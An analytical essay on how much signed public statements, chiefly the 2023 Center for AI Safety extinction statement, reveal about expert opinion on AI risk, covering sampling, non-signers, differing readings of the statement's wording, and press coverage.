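# Signed statements on AI risk as evidence of expert opinion

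## What a list of signatures is evidence of

Since 2023, researchers and executives who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have signed several short public statements about its dangers. Journalists and campaigners often cite the lists of signatories as evidence of what experts think. The best-known list is attached to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed this extinction statement at its launch, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in the New York Times. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of three leading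 AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* was a typical report, and MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) had nearly the same headline. "Experts warn" is true if a few dozen experts do, but many readers will take it to mean experts in general. Further down, the BBC article quoted Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and who thought such warnings overblown. The BBC added that many other experts also found the fear of extinction unrealistic. The headline and the article can both be accurate because they can refer to different experts.

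People use a list of signatures to judge whether any serious expert holds a view, what share of experts hold it, and whether it is true. A list that answers one of these questions well may not answer the others at all.

### Whether any serious expert holds the view

A list of signatures is good evidence that some experts take a concern seriously and are willing to say so publicly, which is roughly what its organizers meant it to show. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to "open up discussion" and show that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice publicly without losing standing. Sunetra Gupta,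 an Oxford epidemiologist who co-wrote a contested declaration on COVID-19 policy, made the same case for that declaration. She said in Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* that it had "opened the door" for scientists who had felt unable to state their views.

If someone believed in early 2023 that no leading computer scientist took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, Hinton's signature is enough to show they were wrong, however many people did not sign. A direct statement of belief is better evidence of a person's opinion than a signature. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems behave as intended, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

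It is easy to find an expert who supports a given view on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Both are serious experts, but they cannot both be right, and neither man's opinion indicates how the rest of the field divides.

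### What a share requires

A share of opinion has to be measured within a defined group, which statisticians call the target population. For a question about fluoride, it might be every licensed dentist in Ohio. For AI, it might be everyone who published at a leading machine-learning conference last year, or the technical staff of the largest companies, and those two groups could well differ. The signers of the extinction statement don't make up a group of this kind. The Center sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second category includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, a US congressman and a climate scientist. So the BBC could call the signers experts, while Roose called them "industry leaders" and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) called them "top AI executives".

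A share also needs a denominator: the number of people who could have signed, or whom the organizers asked. Thirty teachers' signatures on a petition represent most of the teachers in a school with 35, but only a tenth in a school with 300. Organizers of public statements rarely publish this figure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains how staff verified the signatures and mentions that leaders from Meta had not signed, but it doesn't give the number of people asked. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* gives the number of signers and their countries and names one non-signer, again LeCun, but it gives no denominator either. Readers can notice his absence because there are only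 three 2018 Turing laureates, but they can't tell which less prominent researchers read the letter and didn't sign.

Critics sometimes compare the number of signers with the size of a group they choose themselves. About 500 scholars signed a 2019 declaration that there is no climate emergency, and RealClimate's *More than 500 people misunderstand climate change* (2019) compared them with the roughly 20,000 people who attend the American Geophysical Union's annual meetings, a ratio of 2.5%. But those 20,000 were not the group the organizers had asked to sign, and signers need not have attended such a meeting. The same calculation gives an even lower figure for the extinction statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected about 21,800 names from one year's papers at six leading AI venues, and the statement's 350 signers equal 1.6% of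 that number. Anyone who takes the 2.5% as proof that the climate dissenters are a fringe should conclude the same about Hinton and Bengio. The climate dissenters are a fringe, but the evidence for that is what publishing climate scientists think, and the number of people who didn't sign the declaration adds very little.

A list or sample can also be self-selected, meaning that people choose whether to join it, and those who do may differ in opinion from those who don't. For example, people whose gardens are in the path of a new bypass are more likely than others to call a radio phone-in about it. Gigafact's *Do the 31,000 signatures of the OISM Petition Project* (2025) examined an American petition against the climate consensus that anyone who claimed a science degree could sign. Even if all 31,487 signatories had such a degree, they would make up only 0.25% of US science graduates. With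 a public statement, selection usually happens twice, since organizers choose whom to approach and those people then choose whether to sign.

The last tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a colleague arrives with a wet umbrella, and the chance of that is 60% when it is raining and 1% when it is dry. The ratio is 60, so the odds of rain become 60 times what they were before. She is about equally likely to own an umbrella in either weather, so the ratio for that fact is close to 1 and learning it barely changes the odds.

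### A model of the count

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

Signers = N × r × (p × s1 + (1 − p) × s0)

The target population has N people, and the organizers reach a share r of them, so N × r people decide whether to sign. A share p of those reached hold the view. Each person who holds it signs with probability s1, and each of the others signs with probability s0.

s1 is probably well below 1. People who agree with a statement may dislike its wording or its other signatories, or may never open the email. Some object to petitions in general, and so may not sign even those they fully agree with. *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (The Faculty Lounge, 2019) reports that Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, holds that philosophers should not sign petitions at all, since arguments ought to stand on their merits.

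We also can't safely assume that s0 is zero. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed early signers of another 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Its answer to whether all 50,000 signers believed with certainty in existential risk from AI is "almost certainly not", and it extends this doubt to the experts whom the organizers had approached in person. Climate scientists at RealClimate (2010) similarly doubted that every signer of the letters in their own field believed every point.

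Suppose 200 of the 20,000 researchers in a field have signed a statement. For simplicity, let s0 be zero, so that only people who hold the view sign. At least two very different fields would produce that list.

| | Field where half agree | Field where one in twenty agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached (r) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| People reached | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share holding the view (p) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
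| Holders among those reached | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance that a holder signs (s1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Signers | 200 | 200 |
| Holders in the whole field | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A count of 200 is about equally likely in the two fields (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it should not change anyone's view of which hypothesis is right. If nobody who disagrees with the statement signs it (s0 = 0), p equals the signers' share of the field, here 0.01, divided by r × s1. Since r and s1 cannot exceed 1, p must be at least 1%. It could be as high as 100%. If everybody in the field agreed, but the organizers reached one researcher in ten and one in ten of those signed, the list would again have 200 names.

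Publishing the number of people asked would separate the two fields in the table, because 200 signers out of 2,000 is 10% and 200 out of 10,000 is 2%. It would not determine p, because a signing rate of 10% fits both a population where half agree and a fifth of those sign and one where a tenth agree and all of them sign. To determine p, someone would have to ask the people who declined why they didn't sign.

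The formula also favors the organizers by assuming that they reach holders and non-holders at the same rate. In practice, people send drafts to colleagues who are likely to say yes. In the earlier example of a field where half agree, the organizers reached 1,000 holders. Those could be 1,000 out of 10,000 holders, or they could be every holder in the field. If they are every holder, only 5% of the field agrees, but the number of people asked, the signing rate and the list of names are the same.

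Now suppose s0 rises to 0.01, so that one non-holder in a hundred signs, out of politeness or a wish to see the topic discussed. In the field where one in twenty agrees, the organizers reached 9,500 non-holders, who now add 95 names, nearly a third of a list of 295. Each signature is still strong evidence about the person who gave it. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.01, or 40, which moves the odds that a given researcher holds the view from 19 to 1 against to about 2 to 1 in favor. But the list no longer shows that at least 1% of the field holds the view. If the organizers reached all 20,000 researchers and nobody held it, 1% of them would still sign, producing a list of 200. For the extinction statement, other evidence rules out this possibility, because several signers have argued the same point elsewhere.

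### How a survey differs

A survey starts from a defined list of people, the sampling frame, and records "no" as well as "yes". Grace and colleagues looked for email addresses for 21,800 names, ended up with 18,459 that worked, and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. They kept the invitation vague so that people would not decide whether to take part based on the topic. Of those who answered one question, 57.8% put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The other 42.2% put it lower, and a signatory list has no place to record such people. Respondents still select themselves, since most of those invited did not reply, but this distorts the result less than it does with a signatory list. For a survey, s1 and s0 are the chances that a holder and a non-holder reply. If the two are equal, the share of holders among the replies will match p, apart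 from chance error, however low the response rate is. If holders reply at 20% and non-holders at 10%, an evenly split field will look two-thirds in favor. That error is serious, but researchers can look for signs of it, and it is limited compared with the uncertainty left by the count of signatures, which was consistent with any share from 1% to 100%.

### Whether the view is true

If someone did establish p, the relevant likelihood ratio would compare how probable that much agreement is if AI threatens extinction with how probable it is if AI does not. Nobody has measured either probability. Grace and colleagues warn against treating AI researchers' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, because these researchers are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. They still consider the predictions useful as one piece of evidence among several. The Center for AI Safety made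 a stronger claim in its press release, which described the coalition of signers as "establishing" that the risk is among the world's most important problems, but signatures can establish only that the signers think so.

Callard's objection to petitions by philosophers also applies to other petitions. In a passage that The Outline quotes, she complains that numbers create "a pressure to believe that isn't grounded in explanatory force". Another adherent does not help explain why a view is correct. That seems right for readers who can work through the argument themselves. Most people cannot do this with machine learning, and for them the testimony of those who can is evidence. How much another signature adds depends on whether the signer judged the matter independently. For this reason, Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was skeptical of relying on the number of experts who hold a view. Coady (2006),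 in *When Experts Disagree*, rejected the general principle behind Goldman's argument and gave a qualified defense of the practice, but took seriously the problem of information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others before them did.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one expert's agreement is twice as probable if a claim is true as if it is false. If ten experts judge the claim independently and all agree, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 1,024 (two multiplied by itself ten times). If nine of them follow the tenth, it multiplies the odds by only 2. People who signed the extinction statement after its publication could see Hinton's and Bengio's names on it before they decided, and a count of names can't show how many of them would have reached the same judgment alone.

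## The 2023 extinction statement and the people who did not sign it

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea for the extinction statement. He proposed a single sentence instead of another long letter, so that more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety organized the signing and hosts the list. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he hoped to unite experts who worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies. He said a menu of "30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that with a longer text "people might object to small details." The short text brought in more names but left open what each signer meant.

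### How the Center collected the names

According to Roose, the organizers first shared the statement with a few high-profile experts, including Hinton. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. Those employees may well have known that Hinton was on board, so the kind of cascade that worried Coady could have started before any names were published.

The order of the names may reflect other routes to signing. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, has nine physicists and astronomers in a row, from universities such as Yale, Oxford and Stanford, and a cluster of psychologists further down. This would fit invitations sent to one discipline at a time, though the Center may have sorted the names that way.

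Staff confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's press release. People could also sign through a web form, which asked for a name, title, affiliation and work email address, and then sent a message for the signer to confirm. These checks make it likely that the people listed did sign, but they don't test whether a signer knows anything about AI.

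The Center also left some signatures out. Shortly after the launch, someone helping the organizers explained that they published only names that met a certain standard, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. A person could therefore sign the statement, confirm the email and still not appear. The published total counts only the signers whom the Center judged notable enough, and many more people may have tried to sign.

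The two categories on the list are rough. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's form includes the option "I am an AI scientist", which suggests that people who signed through the form classified themselves. In a fuller copy of the list from October 2024, the Center lists a director of marketing science at Meta under "AI Scientists" and the head of AI research at Google Cloud under "Other Notable Figures". Such oddities are probably too few to change the totals much, but the number of "AI scientists" on the list depends partly on how signers described themselves.

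Hand counts of the two copies give these approximate figures:

| | 31 May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All names | 375 | 690 |
| "AI Scientists" | 160 | 310 |
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |

About 100 of the 160 "AI Scientists" on the earlier copy were professors, which roughly matches the usual description of the launch list as including more than 100 AI professors. More than half of the signatories on the earlier copy were not AI scientists, even by this loose standard. They included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes.

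### Four kinds of non-signer

A person's name may be missing from the list because the organizers never contacted them, they saw the request and did nothing, they agreed but didn't want to sign, or they disagreed. Readers can't tell from the list which reason applies. The Center may know how many people it asked and how many refused, since its staff handled the emails, but there appears to be no published figure.

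Among those who did not sign, the largest group by far is probably people who were never asked. The organizers worked outward from a few eminent researchers, and a network of that kind reaches some places much better than others. The copy from 31 May lists seven "AI Scientists" at the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor. It lists only one at Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the largest AI faculties in the world, and he also has a post at Oxford. The difference may be because more of Toronto's professors got an email from somebody they knew, which seems at least as likely as their being more worried.

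People who stayed off the list cannot be assumed to have declined to sign, even though the web form was open to everyone after the launch and the news was hard to miss. Most people who read about a petition never consider whether to sign it, even if they agree with it. About 315 more names had appeared by October 2024, and all of those people would have counted as non-signers on 31 May 2023. They include Bill Gates and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI whose fellow founders Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman were all on the earlier copy. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, was also missing from that copy, and it would have been wrong to take his absence or theirs for disagreement.

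People who ignore an emailed request don't state their reasons, so their silence is hard to document. Some of it is due to inattention. In the first days, some people filled in the Center's form but overlooked the message asking them to confirm, and the organizers had to make that message more noticeable. If people who had already decided to sign could miss the confirmation message, many others must have meant to look at the statement later and forgotten.

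There is better evidence that people can agree with a statement and still not sign it. Hinton was in that position until the spring of 2023. Meyer notes that Hinton avoided criticizing any company while Google employed him, so a similar statement a few months earlier might well have gone out without its most famous signatory. Hendrycks told Roose that some industry leaders had voiced their concerns only in private until then, and called the statement a "coming-out" for them. Other people share the concern but object to a particular text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is known for his pessimism, signed the extinction statement but had refused to sign the pause letter two months earlier, as the blogger Scott Worley pointed out at the time. Someone who saw only the pause letter's signatures could have mistaken him for a skeptic.

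Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter, but Meyer found neither of them on the new list. Musk's absence probably does not mean he had stopped worrying about AI in the meantime. The organizers may never have asked him, or he may have been busy or disliked something about the project.

Some non-signers did disagree, most clearly LeCun, but also the computational linguist Emily Bender. She wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" that companies were doing in the name of AI, and Meyer adds that she had long taken this view of such appeals. We know what LeCun and Bender think because they said so in public, and we would know it without the Center's list. The list adds nothing to what we know about non-signers who haven't spoken.

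The same uncertainty applies to whole companies. Meta's leaders had not signed at the launch, and CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had signed either. LeCun led AI research at Meta, so a plausible explanation there is that leaders disagreed with the statement, and his staff may have been reluctant to contradict him. But the statement had circulated through personal contacts to several of the large companies, and it may never have reached many people at the others. Two Meta employees had signed by October 2024, which shows little more than that the company's staff were not unanimous.

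### The same signers in different groups

The share of experts who signed depends on which experts one counts. The table uses the names on the copy of the statement from 31 May 2023, but its numbers of OpenAI employees and AI professors are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Group | Signers | Size of group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 100% |
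| Authors of the standard AI textbook | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Winners of the 2018 Turing Award | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Authors of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| OpenAI employees, if there were 500 | 15 | 500 | 3% |
| AI professors, if there were 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Authors at leading AI venues | 100 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |

Both authors of the book from which a generation of students learned AI signed the warning about extinction, so it is hard to maintain that only outsiders worry. But the organizers knew who had signed when they decided which groups to mention, and almost any list of 375 prominent people would include a large share of some small group picked afterward. The Center for AI Safety's press release highlights "two authors" of the standard textbook on deep learning and "an author" of the one on reinforcement learning, without naming the co-authors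 who hadn't signed, Aaron Courville and Richard Sutton. It also counts three Turing Award winners, including Martin Hellman, a cryptographer whom the Center lists under "Other Notable Figures".

The percentage of a company's employees who signed is hard to interpret because it counts lawyers, recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Suppose OpenAI had 500 employees, including 100 researchers, and 15 employees signed, including 12 researchers. Then 3% of all employees would have signed, but 12% of researchers. Neither figure would show what the researchers who didn't sign thought.

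The 0.5% figure at the bottom looks more like a measurement, because the group is large and nobody chose it to flatter the signers. But it is still a rough share, because some of the 100 professors had retired or had not published at those venues in the relevant year, and it leaves out signers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI who publish there regularly. Counting all 160 "AI Scientists" would raise it to 0.8%, and counting the 310 listed in October 2024 would raise it to nearly 1.6%. That increase comes from the Center printing more names and doesn't show that support among researchers almost doubled between the two dates.

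The 0.5% would measure support only if the organizers had asked all 20,000 authors and everyone who agreed had signed. The other 99.5% would be opponents only if each of them had considered the statement and rejected it. If a rival group had published an equally short statement that AI poses no risk of extinction, and had collected 100 signatures from the same 20,000 authors, counting non-signers as opponents would mean that 99.5% of the field rejected each statement, even though the two contradict each other. Replies to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which drew on the same group, also show that many researchers had an opinion about the risk but had not signed the Center's statement.

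### Common knowledge

The organizers could fairly reply that they were never trying to measure a percentage. The Center for AI Safety's statement page says the statement aims to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People who each know something privately may not speak about it until it is common knowledge.

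In a department of twenty researchers, eight might worry about extinction but never mention it because each thinks the others would find the idea ridiculous. Their silence then seems to confirm that assumption. Telling each of them separately that seven colleagues agree would help only somewhat, because each still wouldn't know whether the others had been told, and might expect them to act embarrassed if the subject came up. A front-page story naming Hinton would work better, because everyone in the department would have seen it and could assume the others had too. The eight could then raise the subject by mentioning the news.

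Hendrycks believed that the field was in roughly this state. He told Roose that people, even within the AI community, were wrong to think there were only "a handful of doomers", and that many would express concern in private. If he was right, he organized the statement sensibly. Showing that there are more than a handful takes several dozen credible names, no matter how many people decline. Making the view respectable takes signatories whom nobody can dismiss as cranks, which is a reason to start with Hinton and set a standard for the rest. A random sample of 375 conference authors would be far better for estimating a percentage but nearly useless for this purpose, because most deans and reporters would not recognize anyone in it.

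The sentence also had to be acceptable to people with different theories of the danger. Meyer reports that Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped it would inspire more thought about policies, so he seems to have seen it as the start of a discussion, with details to come later. For that purpose, the statement did not need to show what share of experts agreed with it.

The list achieved much of what the organizers wanted. Several people who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement, including Altman, who had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully", and reporters asked the White House about it. A junior researcher who raised the subject could now point out that the heads of three companies had signed.

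It is harder to say how much of this the statement itself achieved, because the subject was already coming into the open. More than 1,000 people had signed the pause letter in March, Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely, and Altman had warned the Senate in May that the technology could "go quite wrong". The list may have kept growing because the first names encouraged others to come forward, as the theory of common knowledge predicts, or equally because invitations were still going out and staff were working through a backlog of confirmations. To tell which, someone would have had to ask researchers before and after the launch how many of their colleagues they thought were worried. If the statement worked as intended, those guesses should have risen.

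Leaving lesser-known signatories off the published list may also have worked against the statement's aim. One supporter complained soon after the launch that academics looking for like-minded colleagues needed to know who at their own university had signed, since they were unlikely to collaborate with Hinton or the head of Google DeepMind. In the department of twenty, a list that left out the eight as too obscure would make the subject easier to raise, but none of the eight would learn who the other seven were.

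Using a list of signatories to correct a false impression of what colleagues think can create a new one. If people believe that only five researchers are worried, 160 names will show them that they are wrong, but not how far to revise their estimate. Someone who moves from "almost nobody" to "almost everybody" has gone beyond the evidence. If enough people do this, the new impression can become as hard to challenge as the old one, and researchers who think the risk is negligible might start to keep quiet.

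### What the press made of it

Some launch-day reports encouraged this kind of overgeneralization. Roose described all of the more than 350 signers as executives, researchers and engineers "working in A.I.", which is not true of Dennett, McKibben or Grimes. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) similarly called them "AI-involved business leaders and academics". Citing the Center's website, it also said that the statement was meant to highlight the rising level of concern among "those most versed in the technology". The website refers to a growing number of experts and public figures. The number of worried people can grow while their share stays the same or even falls, especially in a fast-growing field, whereas a rising level of concern among the best-informed is a claim about that whole group.

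Vincent wrote in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, published by the Australian broadcaster ABC, that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". But the leaders of Meta, one of the biggest, had not signed the statement.

The Center's press release may have made such readings easier. It contains one percentage, from a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and the release presents the statement as affirming that growing public sentiment. A reader who saw this figure next to the phrase "historic coalition of AI experts" could easily assume that the experts had been polled too.

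## What the 2023 sentence committed its signers to

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Each signer presumably accepted some reading of it, but not necessarily the one a reporter had in mind the next day. Four of its phrases can be read in very different ways.

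| Phrase | Weakest reading | Strongest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "risk" | The chance is above zero and too large to ignore | Extinction is more likely than not unless people act soon |
| "extinction from AI" | AI contributes to a disaster, perhaps in human hands, that could end up killing everyone | AI systems that nobody controls kill every human being |
| "global priority" | Governments should give the problem some money and attention | The problem is one of the few most important and urgent in the world |
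| "alongside" | AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war | AI is as dangerous as they are and deserves as much effort |

People who wanted different policies could sincerely sign the 2023 sentence. Someone who accepted the four weak readings would want governments to add AI to the dangers they study and prepare for, while someone who accepted the four strong readings might want companies to stop building advanced AI altogether.

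The sentence gives no probability, date or condition for the "risk" it mentions. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 2%, and that Yudkowsky put it above 90%. Both men signed the statement, which was published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The missing condition may matter as much as the missing number. Two people who agree about the technology might give estimates of 30% and 3% because the first assumes that nobody acts to reduce the danger, while the second allows for the precautions she expects governments to take.

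Hendrycks, who organized the statement, seems to have meant "from AI" broadly. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that he described "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including people using AI to create bioweapons. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI developer Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan read the phrase more narrowly. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they called it ambiguous but thought it implied "an autonomous rogue agent". They asked why the signers had ignored people who misuse AI, a risk that Hendrycks apparently meant to include.

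*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the statement, contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with a gradual build-up of smaller harms, usually called social or ethical risks, that eventually passes a critical threshold. A signer who worries mainly about these harms could therefore have an existential catastrophe in mind without imagining a superintelligent system causing it. "Existential" is also broader than "extinction", since it covers a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. *Extinction from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, makes no allowance for these other meanings and tells readers that experts "really do mean that everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die". Some signers do mean this, but the signatures don't show how many.

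The organizers themselves gave "alongside" a strong reading. The Center for AI Safety headlined its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement compares the priority each problem should get, whereas the headline compares the size of the dangers and omits pandemics. Further down the release, Hendrycks calls for "the same level of effort" as the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Roose similarly wrote "on a par with". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* went further and described the signers as proclaiming an "extinction crisis", a phrase that does not appear in the statement.

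### Bruce Schneier's clarification

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but had second thoughts within two days of its launch. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, posted on 1 June 2023, he said the press coverage had surprised him, and cited headlines in the New York Times and the BBC. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the statement to mean this.

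He also described what he was thinking when he signed. In a talk at a security conference the month before, he had argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of governance, and had listed AI with the internet, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as technologies that could bring catastrophe through bad incentives or hacking. When the request arrived, he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparison.

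Schneier had held this view for years. He quoted a passage from his 2018 book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he had called himself "less worried about AI" and described the fear of it as a reflection of our own society. He still thought people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots, because these systems act directly on the physical world. Readers could have guessed from the book, but not from the list of signatories, that he did not expect extinction. He ended by saying that he should learn not to sign group statements.

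Even the weakest reading of "extinction" in the table requires some real chance that everyone dies, and Schneier didn't think there was one, so choosing a weak reading doesn't explain his signature. In the earlier formula's terms, he is a non-holder who signed, so s0 is above zero for this statement. It is hard to tell from one case how far above. There may be others like him, since many people who misread a petition would never notice or would prefer not to admit it. But he was not an AI researcher, and it is hard to believe that Hinton overlooked the word.

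### What other signers seem to have meant

On the day of the launch, Lazar and colleagues wrote that "most signatories" believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They introduced this claim with "We think that, in fact" and cited no interviews or poll to support it. Schneier quoted the passage and agreed with it.

Their evidence was the signers' behavior. They reasoned that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. Researchers with the same belief should call for eliminating such systems instead of trying to make them safe. The signers were doing neither, so presumably they did not believe it. I don't think this inference is strong enough to support a claim about most of the signers,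 because people who fear a technology can have reasons to keep working on it. An executive might believe that a less careful rival would build it anyway, and a researcher who thinks the danger is real but fixable would try to fix it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had somewhat better evidence. He wrote in Undark magazine that he knew many of the signers, some of them as mentors and friends, and thought most were "genuinely concerned" about a risk of extinction on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Calo himself considers the risk low and was criticizing the statement, so he had little reason to exaggerate their sincerity. But the signers a law professor knows may not be typical, and he doesn't report what any of them told him. His impression is also compatible with the guess by Lazar and colleagues, which is mostly about timing, since a signer might expect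 runaway AI in 2060 and still rank it with nuclear war today.

Bengio's published views fit only part of that guess. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he agreed that AI still lacked fundamental pieces but expected superhuman AI within 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence. He took extinction seriously, and argued that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is so large. He also counted some survivable outcomes as catastrophic, such as severe damage to human rights and democracy.

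*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 2023 statement as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat. It also quotes Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's of a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither figure is a probability of extinction. Altman's remark that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" is about extinction but includes no number. All three men evidently meant something strong when they signed, but their views don't establish a consensus in the field, and the statement never mentions misalignment.

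Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed the statement as chief executive of Inflection AI. In September 2023 he called the talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, including privacy and bias (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*). This is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of "global priority". But in the same interview he wanted to restrict AI systems that improve themselves, and suggested that work on them might require a license, as handling anthrax or nuclear materials does. He may have wanted precautions against an extreme danger while finding the public debate about it useless, or he may have changed his mind over the summer.

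Researchers interviewed signers of the pause letter about their reasons, but nobody seems to have done the same for the extinction statement. The signers of that statement who explained their reasons volunteered them, and most were already famous.

### Signing at 0.1% and at 50%

Even signers who read every word the same way could have very different forecasts. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives, slightly more than the number of deaths that governments officially attributed to COVID-19. Someone who believes the chance is that low can therefore sincerely rank AI with pandemics. At 50%, the expected loss is 4 billion lives, and the same sentence seems to understate the risk.

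The two signers would disagree as soon as somebody proposed a policy. Suppose a slowdown in AI development would halve the risk but also delay new medicines, leading to 10 million deaths.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Expected lives saved by halving the risk | Worth 10 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 4 million | No |
| 2% | 160 million | 80 million | Yes |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 800 million | Yes |
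| 50% | 4 billion | 2 billion | Yes |

People with the same forecast can disagree about policy too. In the discussion under *Statement on AI Extinction*, one commenter thought that even a 10% chance of doom would probably justify delaying AI for a few years. Another replied that someone who accepted the 10% estimate might still refuse to join a coalition for delay, for fear that the delay would last much longer than planned.

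Some people don't accept this kind of arithmetic, because it treats a tiny chance of a vast loss as equivalent to a smaller, certain loss, and because nobody can measure a probability like 0.1% for an event that has never happened. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to 80,000 lives. The calculation also counts only people alive now, and including future generations would make the expected loss much larger at the same probability. But a signer who puts the risk at 0.1% doesn't have to use expected values to sign. Because such reasoning is common and respectable, a signature can't be converted into a forecast.

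A non-signer may think extinction more likely than a signer does. Aaronson signed with an estimate of 2%, while someone with an estimate of 5% could reasonably decline because they consider pandemics far more urgent. The list therefore doesn't separate researchers whose estimates are above some threshold from those whose estimates are below it.

### Whether brevity is a defense

The organizers defend the short text on the grounds that it states an opinion shared by people with different forecasts. Neighbors may disagree about whether a river will flood once in ten years or once in a hundred, and still agree that the town needs a flood plan. If a petition for the plan also specified the height of the wall, half of them might not sign. The council can still learn from the short version that none of the signers thinks the danger is negligible.

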